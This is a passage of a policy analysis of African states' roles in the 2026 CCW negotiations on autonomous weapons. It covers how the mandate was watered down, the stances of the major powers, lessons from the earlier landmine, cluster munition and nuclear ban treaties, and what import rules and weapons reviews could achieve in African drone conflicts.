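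Membership explains part of the difference. Egypt and Nigeria wanted negotiations enough to co-sponsor L.37, but they are not parties to the CCW, so a statement on behalf of the African parties leaves them out. The effort required explains more of it. A group statement covers a government unless it objects, while a joint statement covers only governments that ask to join, and asking requires instructions from the capital and a diplomat with time to obtain them. Burundi is harder to explain, because the Group asked for a negotiating mandate on Burundi's behalf and two months later Burundi declined to vote for one.

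A country's absence from Brazil's list is therefore weak evidence that it was opposed, especially since the list grew to 47 countries after the first reading. Inclusion in the Group's statement is also weak evidence of commitment.

Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that had supported negotiating on the basis of the draft, in individual or joint statements. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW. The total included 26 countries that first expressed support in March, when the African Group made its statement, so many of the 26 were probably members of the Group. African governments were less visible in the detailed work, and none of the countries that Automated Decision Research names as the most frequent speakers in March was African.

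### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Two proposals for a negotiating mandate circulated before the Review Conference opened on 16 November. Løvold reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. No African state sponsored the first proposal, but Egypt had told the First Committee in October that negotiations "should be concluded within a fixed, determined timeframe". As a signatory, Egypt had no vote on whether negotiations would begin.

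The conference lost time at the start, when Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, diplomats had expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organisations speak. The dispute centred on the European Union, but a rule against observer organisations speaking would presumably also silence the African Union and ECOWAS.

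By midweek the Stop Killer Robots campaign had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. African parties probably make up a substantial share of the 98, since the African Group had endorsed a binding instrument in March and the campaign's monitors count group statements. The total does not distinguish governments that spoke for themselves from those a group spoke for. Delegates did the decisive drafting in private, and neither Løvold's account of the outcome nor the Associated Press report quotes an African delegation. The African positions on public record therefore date mainly from the preceding weeks: the Group's request for a mandate, Egypt's request for a deadline, and the three co-sponsorships of L.37.

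Løvold's account of the drafts shows how the majority's proposal shrank:

- At the start of the week, the draft told states to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, it offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, it proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
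- During Friday night, the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without one.
- At about two on Saturday morning, it told states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

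Løvold attributes the final objections to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. He holds the United States jointly responsible for weakening the earlier drafts. Both countries had voted against L.37 three weeks earlier and preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

States now have a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. This is a small advance on the previous mandate, which allowed the experts to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument". Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, said the parties had agreed to start drafting an instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement"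 but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty.

The mandate gave the African Group little of what it had asked for in August. The Group had wanted a mandate to negotiate, but the parties removed the word "negotiate". It had also wanted prohibitions and restrictions kept together, and the mandate mentions neither. The parties left open whether the instrument will be binding, so a state that opposes a protocol can contest that point for the next two years and then block the protocol's adoption.

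## Whether a coalition can set the rule without the major military powers

The mandate of November 2026 keeps the talks in a forum where any party can block a treaty. Governments that want binding rules could instead negotiate without the states that refuse, as coalitions did for landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. African states played a large part in all three. The effect of a fourth attempt would depend on which states stay out and what weapons they sell.

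### Who would stay outside

Russia opposes any new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussions and called moving the subject elsewhere counterproductive.

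The United States also resists binding rules, but its delegate to the meeting proposed several more years of talks, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges on how armed forces apply existing law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, mentions a US proposal to spend five years sorting out a mandate. Diplomats quoted there accused Russia of filibustering but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. But in his 2025 National Security Strategy, President Trump vows that America will dominate autonomous weapons systems, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

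China says it would support a ban, but a very narrow one. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the government proposed prohibiting weapons that have all five of these features:

- they carry a sufficiently lethal payload
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, situations and targets
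- they learn from their surroundings and expand their own abilities beyond what people expected

The ban China describes would cover only autonomous weapons that their users cannot recall. Few armies would want such a weapon, since it could turn on their own troops, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A drone that searches a town for men carrying rifles would fall outside the ban if its crew could recall it. China would require human control over the weapons it considers acceptable, but would let each country choose its own measures. It could therefore sign such a treaty and give up almost nothing. The ban on weapons outside human control that the African Group demanded in 2018 would have gone much further.

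China abstained in the First Committee's 2023 vote on autonomous weapons and in the General Assembly's December 2024 vote. It did not oppose the October 2026 resolution; allAfrica lists the five states that did as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. In September 2026 its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and hoped that the Review Conference would agree on a "mutually acceptable mandate". Bot Mutiny lists China among the states that expressed support for or openness to a new protocol in November. But China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and stresses consensus, so its openness to a protocol there is weak evidence that it would join a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

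A second group of producers may matter more to an outside treaty. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's list of countries that resisted a binding law, which includes the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. The same report describes European and NATO states as willing to consider a protocol, so some of these positions are probably not fixed. France, for example, told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work towards any mandate that had consensus.

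### The case for going ahead

The first argument is procedural, and it is sound. A General Assembly majority can convene a treaty conference, as it did for the nuclear ban, or a willing government can invite others to a stand-alone one. The rules of all three earlier conferences let a two-thirds majority settle disputes. A new conference could also admit states outside the CCW, including Egypt, Nigeria and Ghana, as equals. Bot Mutiny reports that Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair on the last day of the Review Conference over the exclusion of non-members from the negotiations.

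It is less certain that a majority wants to leave the CCW. The states that voted for the October 2026 resolution asked the CCW's parties to negotiate, and the Assembly has never voted on starting treaty talks elsewhere. It did mandate informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. But that autumn's resolution only encouraged "further exchanges", as Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

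The idea of leaving the CCW dates back to at least December 2021, when the previous Review Conference failed. Amnesty International UK then compared the blocked majority's position to the conditions that had produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw the failure as the best opportunity in years for effective action. Governments stayed in the CCW for another five years.

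African votes would help a conference reach a two-thirds majority, since the continent has more than a quarter of the UN's members and most of them have backed the yearly resolutions. Nigeria could help organise the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Nigeria co-sponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines to press for negotiations. But a large vote would only produce a text. To matter beyond its members, the treaty would have to make the weapons disreputable enough that manufacturers lose customers and governments outside the treaty hesitate to use or sell them. Evidence on whether a treaty can do this has to come from the earlier bans.

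### What happened with mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

| Treaty | Negotiated in | African part | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Oslo, at a stand-alone conference | South Africa's Jacob Selebi chaired the negotiations; Mozambique hosted the first meeting of parties | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Dublin, at a stand-alone conference | Zambia hosted nearly forty African governments at Livingstone | United States, Russia, China, India |
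| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | New York, at a General Assembly conference | Nigeria and South Africa were among the six leading sponsors | All nine nuclear-armed states |

In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them, so Canada invited governments to negotiate the landmine treaty separately. South Africa, which had produced these mines, renounced them in February 1997 and hosted a continental meeting of experts that May. At the negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

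Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than fifty countries once made mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen did, and open trade between governments had almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose above 6,000 in 2024. These figures fit the claim that the treaty changed behaviour, but they do not isolate its effect. Money for clearance also saved lives, several wars ended, and the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. The ban has done least against armed groups that make their own mines. Mali, Burkina Faso and Nigeria are parties, yet improvised mines still kill people in all three.

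The cluster munition treaty followed a similar course. After the CCW's parties failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in 2006, Norway started a separate process. At Livingstone in the spring of 2008, African governments called for a total and immediate ban. Some European states and Japan wanted exemptions or a transition period in which they could keep using the weapons. In Dublin two months later, the African bloc helped defeat the transition period, though the final text did allow parties to fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions. It also exempted a few advanced munitions with sensors that find a single target each, partly because they leave fewer unexploded bomblets. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to address this use of sensors to find targets, which helped those munitions escape the earlier ban.

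Parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, all the stocks they had declared. The treaty probably also had some effect outside its membership. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, citing weak orders and a political climate that made it hard to get foreign sales approved. That effect did not last once a major war began. Russia and Ukraine, neither a party, have both used cluster munitions, and the United States began sending its own stocks to Ukraine in 2023.

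Libya shows why it matters whether suppliers join. Spain sold the country cluster mortar rounds before signing the cluster munitions treaty in December 2008, and Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired rounds of that type into Misrata in 2011. Libya had not joined the treaty by then, but Spain had, and its membership barred it from selling Libya more. The ban came too late to prevent the rounds' use in Misrata.

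The nuclear ban has had much less effect. The conference adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to one, with African states supplying about a third of the yes votes. No nuclear-armed state took part in the conference or has joined the treaty, and all of them are modernising their arsenals. Some investors have dropped companies that make nuclear weapons, but production has not measurably fallen. The delegate of Singapore, which abstained in the 2017 vote, told the September 2026 meeting that a binding instrument on autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities stayed out.

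The two more successful treaties also lacked the United States, Russia and China. But unlike the nuclear ban, they included many countries that had made or stockpiled the banned weapons, such as the United Kingdom, France and Germany. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore need many of the lesser producers, but not every great power. Several of these producers, including the same three European states, are on the Guardian's list of governments that resisted a binding law.

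Recent withdrawals weaken the precedents further. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Swissinfo describes the departures from the landmine treaty as a setback for humanitarian disarmament. They show that governments can disregard the stigma when they fear invasion, though these five took the ban seriously enough to leave before rebuilding their stocks. Autonomous drones would probably be harder to give up than mines, because armies expect more from them. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which a country that shows restraint is at a disadvantage if its enemy does not.

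### South Africa's warning and the reply

South Africa helped to lead two of those three processes, but in September 2026 it advised against a fourth. Its delegate asked the Review Conference for a clear negotiating mandate and cautioned governments against moving the subject outside the CCW. The delegate argued that the convention brings together states with different security interests and technical abilities, and that spreading the work across several forums "risks exacerbating divisions". South Korea also warned against fragmentation. India, which voted against the 2023 resolution in committee, opposed parallel sets of rules and the "stigmatization of emerging technologies", whereas supporters of an outside treaty hope to create stigma.

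The landmine ban split the rules, but it did not remove the weaker obligations of states that refused to join. The CCW's 1996 restrictions on landmines stayed in force and bind the United States, Russia, China and India, while the stricter treaty binds most of the world. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW could likewise exist alongside a modest CCW instrument, provided that diplomats from small missions could follow both negotiations. That would be difficult for African governments, many of which already struggle to attend one.

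Staying in the CCW has also had disadvantages. Løvold argues that the November mandate gives Russia and the United States a veto over any future move towards binding rules there, and that governments serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States can also weaken a text without using a veto. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions in the expert group's report of September 2026. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability and traceability. It also narrowed the draft's scope from international law to humanitarian law alone, leaving out the human rights law that the Freetown delegates had wanted the rules to strengthen.

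South Africa argued for relying on the CCW two months before the Review Conference, when a negotiating mandate still seemed possible. The refusal of that mandate weakens its case but does not show that the absent producers would respect a treaty made without them. As a compromise, states could test the new mandate for a limited time while preparing a conference outside the CCW. These preparations might also give opponents a reason to bargain, but only if enough governments, including some producers, were visibly ready to go ahead with the conference.

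### What a treaty could change in Africa's drone wars

The drone deaths in Sudan, where the UN counted more than 1,630 civilians killed in ten months of 2026, are not evidence of autonomous targeting. A person still picks the target when steering an armed drone onto a market or entering a hospital's coordinates before launch. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would leave such attacks to existing law, which already prohibits deliberate and indiscriminate attacks on civilians. The Sudanese figures show how quickly drones can spread and how badly armed forces can use them, but not what the treaty would have prevented.

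In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to Libya's government in Tripoli had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the drones as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not establish that they had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer has said that an operator must approve each attack. The panel also found that the drones' delivery had broken the UN arms embargo on Libya, and a ban on importing autonomous weapons could fail in the same way.

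Import rules would still have some effect where a government is the buyer. An African party to the treaty could not legally order a banned weapon, and the treaty could oblige it to stop shipments crossing its territory. But Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, would not be bound as a treaty party. Investigators have accused the United Arab Emirates of supplying the group through neighbouring countries, an accusation the Emirates deny. Darfur has already been under an arms embargo for two decades, and another rule would help only if neighbours inspected cargo and outside governments punished suppliers.

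Software updates create a different gap because customs controls would miss them. An army could buy a drone that a pilot must steer and later install an update that lets it recognise and attack vehicles by itself, without any new weapon crossing a border. In allAfrica, Rahel Hassen recommends that African buyers require suppliers to disclose targeting functions and test results, and that they reassess a system after software changes. A government could write those conditions into a contract without waiting for a treaty, but it may lack the bargaining power to get them accepted. A supplier may regard its targeting software as secret and sell to a less demanding customer. A common standard across ECOWAS or the African Union would make refusal more expensive for suppliers.

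Weapons reviews would be the next safeguard. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, among them most African states, to check whether any new weapon they acquire would break international law. Few countries are known to carry out such reviews systematically. A treaty could specify what reviewers must test and when an update requires a new review. The September 2026 report did not settle these questions. Ireland regretted the loss of the requirement to review modified systems, and the United States said that states needed more time to decide when and how to review them. Reviewers would also need engineers, test ranges and access to the software. A poorer government could share these with its neighbours more easily than build them alone.

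Ethiopia, Morocco, Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Nigeria have all bought Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, and Chinese models are also common in Africa. These drones are remotely piloted, so buying them does not contradict a call to ban or regulate autonomous weapons. Morocco is a harder case because it asked for a ban in 2018 and has reportedly since bought Israeli Harop munitions, which can home in on radar signals by themselves, although an operator can also guide them. Under a two-tier treaty, a weapon aimed at radars might be regulated rather than banned, so even this purchase is not necessarily hypocritical.

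The purchases weaken a simpler version of the African case, in which foreign powers make the weapons and Africans suffer from them. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone struck a religious gathering in Kaduna State and killed at least 85 people. The authorities called the strike a mistake. The drone had human operators, so requiring human control would not have prevented the deaths. African governments that ask others for restraint would be more convincing if they published their own rules for drone strikes and investigated civilian deaths.

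African states' security needs affect what they are likely to sign. General Christopher Musa, Nigeria's defence minister, told the New York forum that states needed assurance that restraint would "not undermine their legitimate security interests", according to the Future of Life Institute. A government fighting insurgents may want to keep the option of buying more autonomous systems, especially if the insurgents also have drones. But African armies buy arms from Türkiye and China, neither of which has committed to an outside treaty. If enough of these armies refused to buy systems that failed a common standard, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to meet it even if their governments stayed out of the treaty.
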